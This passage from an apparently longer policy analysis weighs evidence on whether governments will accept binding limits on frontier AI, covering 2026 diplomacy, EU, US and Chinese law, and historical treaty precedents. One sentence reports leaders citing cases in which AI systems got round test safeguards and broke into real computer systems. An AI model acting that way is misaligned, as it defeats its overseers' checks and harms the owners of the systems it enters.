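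However, the setting had changed at a time when events had also made frontier risk urgent, as with the G7 meeting at Évian. Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed American officials, and by September the heads of leading AI companies were talking about slowing down. The two governments agreed to talk in May, before the company heads raised the alarm, which slightly supports the venue view. But a change of subject is not enough to support that view, and the two governments had a better forum for six months without publicly proposing a limit.

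The simplest form of the administration view, that hostility to safety in Trump's administration caused the retreat, fits poorly with the same administration's decision to set up a dialogue on AI risks with its main rival. The evidence fits a revised version much better, in which the administration objects to multilateral rules and institutions, as Kratsios made clear in New Delhi, but will make deals directly with another great power when it sees an advantage. That would explain how Trump could reject global regulation one day and welcome joint guardrails the next.

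A theory revised after the event deserves less credit than one that predicted it. But this revision has some earlier support, because the US refusal at Paris had already looked more like a dislike of multilateral language than an objection to limits. A more serious problem is that Biden also dealt directly with China, at Geneva and Lima, and also got no limit on frontier AI. The US preference for multilateral declarations changed with the administration, but its results with China have been much the same.

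Defenders of the unwillingness view can reply that they expected hotlines and exchanges without a cap, which is a fair description of 2026 so far. The reported rule on military decisions fits their view less well, since it does restrict something. But generals have their own reasons to keep control of major operations, so the rule may require both sides to give up very little.

Analysts who followed the talks mostly expected modest results. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that a formal agreement "may be near impossible", but that the two leaders did not need one and only had to create political space by acknowledging that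 AI poses risks to both countries. 2026 was a fairly good year by her standard, though it produced nothing yet for those who want a cap on training.

The record therefore does little to settle which view is right. It refutes the claim that this administration will not discuss AI risk with other governments, but it does not support the claim that a better forum is enough to produce limits.

### From a channel to a limit

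A direct channel between the US and China still has advantages that no AI summit had. Each government can offer restraint that the other would want and ask for restraint in return. At a summit, the US would have to negotiate a text with dozens of countries that have no frontier developers to hold back.

Having trade officials run the talks could help, even though it seems to suggest that nobody takes the subject seriously. Leicht thought the US would want broader concessions in exchange for a pause, and trade negotiators already handle tariffs and export controls. But progress on AI safety may then depend on the rest of the agenda. The tariff cuts and the truce that Trump and Xi are due to settle in Miami have earlier deadlines and more vocal interest groups behind them.

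The technical work could also help prepare for a binding limit. To run an alert channel properly, the two governments must agree on how dangerous an incident has to be before they report it. Ministers at Seoul set themselves a related task and never finished it. Exchanging test methods might give the two governments a common way to measure what a model can do. A limit would need an agreed danger threshold, a common measure and a way to check compliance. Officials who had worked together for some time might find checks that reveal fewer secrets.

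None of these steps leads automatically to the next, since two governments can warn each other about accidents for decades without agreeing to build less of what causes them. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends starting with narrow risks that the two sides can treat as technical problems. It says that red lines and restrictions on releasing models might enter the dialogue eventually, but only after gradual confidence-building has restored some trust. It also recommends keeping export controls and regulatory cooperation out of these talks. This approach may be the best way to keep the two sides talking, but it excludes the bargain over chips that a limit would probably require, and it may take too long if dangerous systems arrive within a few years.

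The new channel may not last that long either. The Geneva channel held one round of talks and ended with the administration that opened it. The new one depends on good relations between the two presidents and on the Treasury Secretary's interest in it. If it has no permanent staff by January 2029, the next administration may have to start again, as this one did.

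## Whether governments accept binding AI rules in other forums and at home

A government that objects to limits in principle can be expected to avoid them in treaties, at the United Nations and in its own law. Direct talks between the US and China produced no limit in 2026. Other forums and national legislatures also provide useful evidence, because many more governments took part and some of the rules they accepted are binding.

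### A treaty that leaves training alone

American negotiators fought to keep the Council of Europe's convention on AI from placing direct duties on private companies. The Council of Europe (2026) calls the convention the first legally binding international treaty to make the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The US, the UK and the EU were among the ten that signed it on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature, according to Eunews (2024). Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026.

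Canada and Japan signed the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* on 11 February 2025, the second day of the Paris summit, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database. Both also endorsed the Paris statement, which dropped frontier risk. So two governments that let the Seoul thresholds lapse were willing, on the same day, to sign a text that creates legal duties on AI.

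However, those duties require very little of frontier developers. The convention applies fully to public authorities and to anyone acting for them. For other private companies, each country chooses between applying the convention's obligations and taking "other appropriate measures". Ukraine, for example, chose the second option when it signed, according to the Treaty Database. The convention also exempts national security and most research on systems that are not yet available for use, which is the stage at which a cap on training would have to apply. Its closest provision to a prohibition is a duty to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses that a government considers incompatible with human rights, and a government can meet that duty by making the assessment and finding no need for a ban.

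Even this treaty has moved slowly. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, but the EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts only towards the total of five. At the end of June the Dutch database still listed no date for the treaty's entry into force.

### What governments said at the United Nations

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The General Assembly had created it by resolution, and every member state could attend, as Tanner and colleagues note. Delegations came from 163 countries, along with more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, counted more than 170 countries in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026).

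None of them had to accept or refuse a limit. The Dialogue's mandate is to exchange best practices, share experience and "build common approaches", according to the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Its main product was a summary by the two co-chairs. The summary's recurring themes included unequal access to AI, infrastructure, human rights and the protection of children, which are close to the themes of the New Delhi summit. Like that summit, the Dialogue is weak evidence of whether governments would reject binding limits, because nobody proposed any.

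The Security Council meeting of 23 September was more revealing because the speakers disagreed about controls. France convened it, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, briefed the members. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways to verify what frontier models can do. OpenAI's Sam Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could keep them safe.

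Michael Kratsios replied for the US, telling the Council that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create a new global governance structure, according to Borenstein and Peltz (2026), *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk*. A year earlier he had told the Council that the US would "totally reject" centralised international control of AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The 2026 statement is better evidence for the unwillingness view than anything the US did at the summits, because it rejects a pause. At Paris the US had objected mainly to multilateral language, but here it opposed slowing development at all. However, Kratsios was answering speeches, not a draft that would also have restrained China, and two months later Trump was talking about joint guardrails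 with Xi.

Other governments said the opposite. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that the international community "must now regulate AI", as it had regulated the atom. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said that the company heads were right to warn that governments could not leave safety to the companies. He promised to make control of AI central to the UK's 2027 G20 presidency, aiming for a single set of global standards. Britain and France both have frontier AI companies or laboratories to protect, so these statements are some evidence that they are willing to regulate, but neither minister offered a limit that his own country would accept.

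China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Its ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for equal weight to be given to development and security, Xinhua reported. At another Council debate on 24 November, Fu said the UN should be the main channel for governing technology, defended every country's right to use it for peaceful purposes and warned against "erecting technological barriers", according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). That last phrase fits American chip controls well. While asking for rules, China most clearly criticised a restriction that the US had placed on it. Fu did not name any limit on frontier AI that China would accept.

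### Leaders who asked for thresholds again

Two days before the Security Council met, leaders and foreign ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The countries include Norway, Finland, Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories asked for mandatory testing before deployment, independent evaluation and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

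Some of the same governments, including Germany's and Canada's, had let the Seoul thresholds disappear without a public protest. By September 2026 they were asking for an institution that would act on them. The leaders cited, as a reason to act, recent cases in which AI systems had got round test safeguards and broken into real computer systems.

The leaders still stopped short of asking for a limit. Exploring an institution is a small commitment, and convening states only means holding a meeting. They directed their demand for mandatory testing at companies and did not say who would make it mandatory. The US, China, the UK, France, India, Japan and South Korea were not on the list when Finland published it, though others could still join.

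In a separate French initiative, Macron set out three priorities after talks with around 50 heads of government, company leaders and researchers: independent public assessments of advanced models, faster alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026) reported that the participants backed them. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) followed on 10 November and describes the risks of frontier models as "inherently global". The statement from Macron's summit 21 months earlier had left out those risks.

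Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed an accompanying Paris Call and promised to build shutdown mechanisms. CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, objected that the call had no means of enforcement. That objection is hard to dispute, given how companies treated the unenforceable promises they made at Seoul. The Paris texts are good evidence that frontier risk is back on the diplomatic agenda, but much weaker evidence that governments will accept legal duties.

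### The red lines deadline

CeSIA also helped to organise the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which was launched at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025. The organisers asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that no AI system should do, or that nobody should do with AI, and to have the agreement in operation by then, with robust enforcement. More than 200 prominent people and over 50 organisations signed. The signatories included the physics Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, according to Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter*. Semafor thought it unlikely that the US and China would slow down to enact red lines.

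With less than four weeks left, no such agreement appears to exist. Support has grown inside the UN system. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* that Volker Türk, the human rights chief, asked for such limits on 7 September 2026, though as an official he cannot bind any state. Two of the call's organisers returned to the General Assembly that month with AI Safety Connect, which brings together diplomats and AI experts. In the *Statement on RSI 2026* (AI Safety Connect, 2026), they urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors.

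The missed deadline is only weak evidence against quick agreement, because even governments eager for red lines would probably have missed it. Fifteen months is very short for an international agreement with enforcement. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014, and in September 2026 ministers were still asking for treaty negotiations to begin, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). It is more informative that no major power proposed a draft, since the organisers had asked only for a political agreement, which is easier to reach than a treaty.

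### European duties on the most capable models

Governments have gone further in their own law. The EU's AI Act places duties on the developers of general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk in any model whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Developers may exceed that figure, but they must then notify the European Commission, test the model, protect it against theft and attack, assess and reduce its systemic risks, and report serious incidents.

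These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying a different part of the Act, the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. That proposal left the duties on frontier models in place, although critics and some supporters of European regulation often treat it as a retreat from the whole law.

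The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This power covers only the European market, so an American company could keep training the model and selling it elsewhere. Companies may show compliance by following a code of practice, which Meta refused to sign. The code comes closer to limiting development, because its signatories commit to continue developing a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. This is almost the same promise companies made in Seoul, but it is now tied to a law with fines, although companies still write much of the test for what is acceptable.

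The EU gave up fairly little by accepting this law, because most of the frontier AI companies it constrains are American. The Act is therefore solid evidence that European governments accept binding rules on frontier AI, but weaker evidence that they would accept rules that hurt a leading industry of their own.

### American states and Congress

California is a harder test, since several of the leading developers have their headquarters there. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. Developers therefore have a legal reason to keep their word, which they did not have under the Seoul commitments. But the fine is small for companies of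 this size, and they may change their frameworks if they publish the reasons. The law also does not let the state stop a company from training or releasing a model.

In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden developers to release a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amend it to follow California's law more closely, which removed the prohibition. The amended act mainly requires disclosure and incident reporting, and is due to take effect in January 2027. This episode supports part of the unwillingness view, because legislators dropped the only provision that could have blocked a model's release and kept the rest.

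Congress has passed nothing comparable, but by early December 2026 its members had made three proposals that would let the federal government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would set up a regulator within the Commerce Department. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, in the House, contains no binding federal safety standards. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, in the Senate, would require developers to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and allow the government to limit how fast capabilities grow. This last power is the closest of all the American measures to a binding limit on development. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its provisions would take effect after 18 months.

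In December 2025, by contrast, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy. But in June 2026 his administration banned foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, although it did not stop anyone from building them. The ban shows that the administration is willing to restrict an American frontier company at some cost to that company's sales.

### China's control over release

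China already regulates AI, though discussions of a treaty sometimes overlook this. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, companies must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer the public a generative AI service that could sway public opinion. The Chinese government can therefore keep a model from the public, a power that no American regulator has by statute. The measures mainly target political and social content. They do not apply to models that a company develops without offering them to the public, so they would not stop a laboratory from training a dangerous system for its own use.

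China has no general AI law. On 3 November 2026 its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. That cycle normally includes training, so the law could cover more than the present rules do. Nothing published so far indicates that it will contain a cap. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, released on 14 September, offers recommendations on technical safeguards and governance, according to Zhang (2026), in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*.

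| Law or proposal | In force in December 2026? | What the government could stop |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties on the most capable models | Yes | Sale or use in the EU |
| California's frontier AI law | Yes | Nothing; it can fine companies |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, due in January 2027 | Nothing; it can fine companies |
| FRONTIER Act | No, a bill | Models found to be dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | No, a bill | Release without approval |
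| SAFE AI Act | No, a discussion draft | Dangerous models, and growth in capabilities above a set pace |
| China's interim measures on generative AI | Yes | Public services that have not passed assessment |
| China's planned AI legislation | No | Not yet known |

### From a domestic law to a treaty

The EU, California and China already bind frontier developers, so the view that governments will not bind them at all is false. Governments have required developers to disclose and test, and some also control release. But no law now in force in any of these places caps the training of a model, which is consistent with the narrower view that governments are unwilling to limit training.

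Whether a government that limits AI at home should also accept a treaty depends on what the treaty adds. A domestic limit brings the government a gain in safety, *s*, and a loss, *c*, from restraining its own developers. If it passes the limit on its own, it must think that *s* is greater than *c*. A treaty with the same limit adds a loss, *v*, from inspection and a gain, *b*, from a rival's restraint, but the government gets *b* only if the rival complies, which has probability *p*. A government that already has the limit at home should therefore accept the treaty if *p* × *b* is greater than *v*.

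Domestic laws give no evidence about *p* or *v*. California's legislators did not have to decide whether to believe the Chinese government, and Chinese regulators did not have to admit American inspectors. A government can also repeal its own law when circumstances change, but if it leaves a treaty, the other side may stop restraining itself too.

The AI Act offers a little evidence about inspection. It lets the Commission demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code. American companies that sell in Europe already accept this foreign regulator's right to examine their most valuable product in order to sell in a large market. The US government has not accepted it on their behalf and has repeatedly attacked European regulation of American technology. It would worry far more about Chinese inspectors than European ones.

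The value of *c* is uncertain too. A disclosure law takes up some of a developer's staff time and causes it some embarrassment, whereas a cap could make a country lose its lead. A government's acceptance of a disclosure law is therefore poor evidence that it would accept a cap, just as its signature at Bletchley was.

An American law with the SAFE AI Act's limit on the growth of capabilities would be the best evidence yet against the view that governments are unwilling to accept binding limits. The US would be accepting most of the disadvantages of a cap without any Chinese restraint in return, and a treaty would then look like an improvement on limiting itself alone. Such a law would need Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses of Congress, and neither is in prospect.

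## What followed earlier failed arms control and climate talks

Governments have often failed to agree on how to restrain a dangerous technology and then agreed later, in another place or on other terms. Seven earlier failures, over battleships, atomic energy, landmines, germ weapons, the Iranian nuclear programme and (twice) the climate, suggest that failure in one forum doesn't usually mean failure in all of them, so the retreat of the AI summits shouldn't count heavily against binding limits on frontier AI. But the later agreements rarely set the kind of limit that frontier AI would need.

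### A ban on landmines without the great powers

The best precedent for the venue view is landmines. In May 1996, a conference in Geneva to review the UN convention on conventional weapons ended without banning anti-personnel mines, although more than 40 states wanted a ban. The convention's members made decisions by consensus, so a few reluctant governments could block one. The members did tighten the rules on how armies may use mines. Maslen and Herby (1998), in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, recall that many people considered those rules the strictest agreement possible at the time. Both men later took part in the treaty negotiations on behalf of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

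Canada then invited the governments that favoured a ban to Ottawa. When the meeting ended in October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by asking them to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. Austria circulated a draft within weeks. In June 1997, 97 governments signed a declaration in Brussels that listed the essential elements of a ban and repeated Axworthy's deadline. Only governments that supported this declaration could vote at the final conference in Oslo that September, where they could settle disagreements by a two-thirds majority. In December, 19 months after the failure in Geneva, 121 governments signed the treaty. It entered into force on 1 March 1999, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Convention*. The weaker Geneva rules had taken effect only three months earlier, according to the dates on the UN disarmament office's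 page *CCW Amended Protocol II*.

Within two years of the Geneva result, governments agreed to more, so that result was not the most they would accept. The case also shows that a declaration can lead to a treaty very quickly. But the Brussels declaration named the treaty its signatories wanted and the date by which they wanted it, which no AI summit declaration has done.

However, the new forum worked partly because it did not need the leading military powers. In Oslo, the US asked for exceptions, including one for the Korean peninsula. The other governments refused, and the US stayed out of the treaty. China, Russia, India and Pakistan have not signed it either. A limit on frontier AI would fail without the leading AI powers, because if 121 governments agreed to cap training and the US and China did not, most of the leading developers could carry on as before.

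According to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Treaty in Detail*, some governments outside the Mine Ban Treaty comply with it in practice. The US came close for a long time. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the US used banned mines only once in the treaty's lifetime, in Afghanistan in 2002, and made no new ones. But governments can easily abandon this kind of restraint. In 2024 the Biden administration announced that it would send banned mines to Ukraine, and in December 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a new policy that would let American commanders use them anywhere in the world.

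Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland were due to follow within months. All five gave Russia's invasion of Ukraine as their reason. They border Russia, their most likely enemy, which never joined the treaty and kept the weapon they had given up.

A landmine ban that only some countries join also does more good than a similar limit on AI would. Each country that stops laying mines prevents injuries, whatever Russia does. But a cap on AI training protects nobody if a single laboratory outside it builds a superintelligence that its makers cannot control.

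The negotiators also avoided the problem of verification, which would probably be the hardest part of an AI treaty. The ICRC urged them not to let it delay the mine ban, because earlier bans on particular weapons had worked fairly well without it. The negotiators settled for national reports and, where doubts arose, fact-finding missions. A government gains very little by hiding a few mines, but it might gain a great deal by secretly training a far more capable model than its rivals have.

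### From Copenhagen to Paris in the same forum

Climate diplomacy also recovered from a failed summit. More than 100 heads of state or government came to Copenhagen in December 2009 to settle what would follow the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission targets for rich countries. About 25 leaders and ministers negotiated a short political accord. A small group led by Sudan, Venezuela, Bolivia and Nicaragua then refused to join a consensus on it, partly because the leaders had bypassed the formal meetings. After a night of argument, the conference agreed only to "take note of" the accord. The signatories at the Paris AI summit used almost the same words about the Seoul commitments.

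Two months after the Copenhagen summit, Bodansky (2010), a professor of international law, reasoned in *The Copenhagen Climate Change Accord* much as pessimists about AI do now. He wrote that if world leaders could not agree on more under intense public attention, it was hard to see how mid-level negotiators would. He thought the accord might be the "high-water mark" of the climate regime for some time. Almost exactly six years after Copenhagen, governments adopted the Paris Agreement by acclamation.

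The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement both came out of the annual conference of the UN climate convention, and the Paris conference also worked by consensus, so the contrast between them gives little support to the venue view. The bigger change was in governments' legal duties. Under Kyoto, rich countries had a legal duty to meet targets set in international negotiations. Bodansky (2021) explains in *Paris Agreement* that each government now chooses its own target and has no legal duty to achieve it. The legal duties that remain are mostly procedural. Governments must submit a new target every five years, pursue domestic measures aimed at it, and report on their emissions and progress.

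According to Milkoreit, in *The Paris Agreement on Climate Change*, the Copenhagen accord had already proposed this system of pledges and reviews, and negotiators had forcefully rejected it. Bodansky counts a joint announcement in November 2014 by the US and China, the two largest emitters, among the milestones before Paris, and more than 180 states had submitted targets by the time the Paris conference opened. Agreement between the two main rivals may have mattered more than anything about the forum, which is some encouragement for the direct talks between Washington and Beijing on AI.

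But the Paris Agreement is a treaty without a binding limit on emissions. An AI treaty on the same model would oblige each government to choose a risk threshold for its own developers, publish it and report on it regularly, with no duty to enforce it. That would go further than the declarations of the four summits, but governments would be setting their own limits, roughly as companies did under the Seoul commitments. The first round of climate targets fell well short of the agreement's own temperature goals, and its designers relied on later rounds to make up the difference, whereas a government that sets its threshold for superintelligence too high may not have a chance to lower it.

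### Atomic energy after 1946

The Baruch Plan is the most troubling precedent for the unwillingness view. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN's Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority with a worldwide monopoly over most major atomic activities, including everything needed to make a bomb. Violators would face punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which governments would ban nuclear weapons first and only then discuss how to enforce the ban. He also refused to give up the veto. On 30 December the commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The vote achieved nothing because the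 Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, and the plan had failed by early 1947.

The Soviet archives suggest that a different forum or voting rule would hardly have changed Stalin's decision to build a bomb, although the quarrel over the veto took up much of the debate on the Baruch Plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* recounts that he had begun a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Gromyko concluded forty years later that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb".

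The archives also show that a government's public position may reveal little about its intentions. In November 1946 Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, told Stalin that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for omitting international control. Stalin agreed to add a call for permanent control and special inspection bodies. But weeks earlier a Soviet diplomat had privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its policies without "interference or control from the outside", according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Today's calls to keep AI under "human control" may be more sincere, but that can't be judged from the words alone.

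The Americans were also inflexible. They would not give up their bombs until adequate controls existed, and they considered no concessions on the main proposal. Molotov condemned the plan as a way to preserve the American nuclear monopoly. Beijing makes a similar complaint about American proposals to slow AI while keeping chip controls, and a state that is behind has good reason to make it.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came in 1968, twenty-two years after Baruch's speech and a year after the US and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts to a disarmament committee in Geneva. It was far narrower than Baruch's plan. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, while the five that already had them could keep them and promised only to negotiate in good faith about disarmament. A 1963 treaty had banned most nuclear tests, but the two superpowers did not cap their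 own long-range missiles until 1972, by which time each could count the other's launchers from satellites. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) notes that this system took decades to build, although it argues for borrowing from it for AI.

The United States and the Soviet Union eventually accepted limits, but only after both had built the nuclear arsenals Baruch had hoped to prevent. If negotiations on superintelligence followed the same course, governments would accept limits only after the danger had arrived.

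AI is more hopeful in one respect, because governments may have reason to fear losing control of what they build. Stalin had no such reason to fear his own bomb. A government that thought it might lose control of a superintelligence would gain much less from building one first, and under a treaty it would benefit from its own restraint as well as its rival's. This helps only if the governments concerned believe the danger is real, and neither Washington nor Beijing has yet acted as though it does.

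### American refusals that outlasted a president

The administration view implies that a new president can reverse an earlier president's refusal. But in 2001 George W. Bush rejected both the Kyoto Protocol and a draft protocol on inspections for biological weapons, and both American refusals outlasted his presidency.

On 25 July 1997, while the Kyoto Protocol was still being negotiated, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution on it. Biniaz's *What Happened to Byrd-Hagel* reports that the senators objected to any agreement that bound developed countries without binding developing ones in the same period. The resolution applied to agreements reached in Kyoto "or thereafter", according to the summary in ProPublica's *S.RES.98*. President Clinton's government signed the protocol anyway but never asked the Senate to approve it, because approval takes two-thirds of the votes.

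The vote was unanimous, but the senators disagreed widely. In the debate, recorded in the Congressional Record, John Kerry backed the resolution but wanted every country to accept a legally binding commitment by a fixed date, with more time for poorer countries. Chuck Hagel, who had co-sponsored it, opposed any UN body that could inspect, fine or shut down American companies. Pat Roberts of Kansas worried about tractor fuel and methane from cows. He also asked what good it would do to stop American emissions while China and India went on polluting, an objection all his colleagues could support.

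Later administrations kept pressing the same point. According to a commentary published by Columbia Law School, the Bush administration also sought the kind of inclusive and flexible agreement that governments reached in Paris in 2015, but it ran out of time and probably lacked the credibility to win other countries over. Milkoreit finds that American domestic politics heavily constrained the terms of the Paris Agreement. Barack Obama joined it in 2016, 19 years after the Senate vote, without asking the Senate. Donald Trump has since withdrawn from it twice, with Joe Biden rejoining in between. A president can easily join or leave an agreement that demands little, but Kyoto's terms were unacceptable to Washington whoever was in office.

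This is not all bad news for AI limits, because the objection senators shared was that America's competitors would not be bound. An AI cap that also bound China would meet that objection, though it would not satisfy a senator who, like Hagel, disliked inspectors.

Talks on enforcing the ban on biological weapons failed mainly over inspections. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no system for checking compliance, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme after joining it. From 1995 negotiators in Geneva worked on a protocol that would require declarations and allow visits to laboratories. In July 2001 the Bush administration rejected their draft, arguing that the inspections would miss determined cheats while exposing American biodefence work and drug companies' commercial secrets. Clinton's officials had already resisted some of the more intrusive measures. In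 2009 the Obama administration said that it would not revive the protocol talks, and no later president has revived them. In September 2025 Trump promised the UN that he would lead a new effort, separate from the old draft, to enforce the convention with the help of AI.

This may be the closest precedent for frontier AI. The technology has large civilian uses, private companies hold much of it, and inspectors could take valuable secrets. The forum had a mandate to write binding law and most of its members wanted a protocol, but the refusal of one great power, the United States, still stopped them. The United States objected to the drawbacks of inspection, which remained the same under a new administration.

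### Agreements that followed a change of incentives

Leicht expects governments to agree only after their incentives change, and one of his two main precedents is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The Hague peace conferences of 1899 and 1907 had failed to limit armaments, and the naval race continued after the First World War. In his account, it stopped when the British could no longer afford it and the Americans had little need for more naval power. After less than three months of talks, Britain, the US, Japan, France and Italy agreed to fixed ratios of battleship tonnage, scrapped many ships and stopped building new battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions.

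This treaty is the most encouraging precedent for a cap on frontier AI. The leading powers accepted a numerical limit on their own most advanced weapons. The US, which had the industry to outbuild everyone else, opened the conference by offering to scrap ships it was still building. So a country in the lead will sometimes give up part of its advantage, though Leicht's argument about a pause in AI might suggest otherwise.

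However, battleships took years to build and the shipyards were known, so the signatories could watch each other without sending inspectors. A large data centre is also hard to hide, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is training a new model or running an old one. The treaty also moved some of the competition into cruisers, whose numbers it did not limit. A cap on computing power might likewise push developers towards more efficient algorithms. The treaty held for about 14 years. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave and was free of the limits by the end of 1936.

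Leicht thinks his other precedent, the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme, may be more useful for AI. Britain, France and Germany began talks with Iran in 2003, but these collapsed two years later. Sanctions on Iranian oil and banking then became much harsher, Iran elected a more conciliatory president in 2013, and the US began to negotiate directly. Iran eventually accepted strict limits on uranium enrichment in return for relief from sanctions, in a deal that also included Russia and China. Leicht admires the deal because it was narrow, had surprisingly broad support and mostly worked while it lasted. Trump abandoned it in 2018.

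The incentives, the leaders and the participants all changed before the deal, so all three views can cite it as support. It is also a poor model for a cap on the leading AI powers, because the governments that designed it were restraining a weaker country and accepted no limits on their own nuclear programmes. It was also a set of political commitments rather than a treaty, which made it easier for the next president to leave. It might be a better model for the US and China jointly keeping dangerous systems away from others, one of the uses Leicht has in mind.

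His general claim is also hard to prove wrong, because whenever governments agree, someone can say afterwards that their incentives must have changed. The naval case is convincing because the strain on British finances was visible before the conference. Anyone making a similar forecast for AI would have to say in advance which costs or dangers would lead Washington and Beijing to agree, and how large they would have to be.

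### The seven cases compared

| What failed | What followed | Delay | Forum for the later agreement | Did the main powers consent? | Did it cap their own activity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hague talks on armaments, 1907 | Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | 15 years | New conference of five naval powers | Yes | Yes, until 1936 |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 22 years | Different UN-linked committee | US and Soviet Union, yes; China only in 1992 | No |
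| UN talks on landmines, 1996 | Ottawa treaty, 1997 | 19 months | New process outside the UN talks | No | No |
| Kyoto's terms, in the US Senate, 1997 | Paris Agreement, 2015 | 18 years | Same UN conference | Yes, though the US later left | No, national targets do not bind |
| Inspections for biological weapons, 2001 | No protocol | 25 years so far | None | No, the US refused | No |
| European talks with Iran, 2005 | Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | 10 years | Larger group including the US, Russia and China | Yes, until the US left in 2018 | No, only Iran's |
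| Copenhagen climate summit, 2009 | Paris Agreement, 2015 | 6 years | Same UN conference | Yes, though the US later left | No, national targets do not bind |

Some kind of agreement on the same subject followed six of the seven failures, so a failed negotiation is weak evidence that governments will never reach one. But the main powers accepted a binding cap on themselves in only one case, the naval treaty, and the agreement reached fastest was the one they did not join.

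These numbers are not a sound basis for estimating odds. There are few independent cases, and even fewer than the number of rows, because two rows end in the same agreement. The delays also depend on the chosen start and end dates. The 22 years for the Baruch Plan would be 17 if the 1963 test ban counted as the sequel, or 26 if only a cap on the superpowers' own missiles did.

How these cases were selected is a bigger problem. People cite them to make a point, and a failure that led to a famous treaty is easier to remember than one that led to nothing. So the count of six recoveries in seven cases probably overstates how often talks recover. A fair estimate would require a full list of failed negotiations and a count of how many produced a binding limit within, say, ten years.

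The technologies in the table also changed more slowly than AI does. A battleship design stayed useful for a decade or more, and the climate negotiators of 2015 faced much the same problem as those of 2009. An AI treaty that took six years to negotiate would have to govern systems very different from those its negotiators had in mind at the start.

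## How far the summit record should change the estimated chance of a treaty

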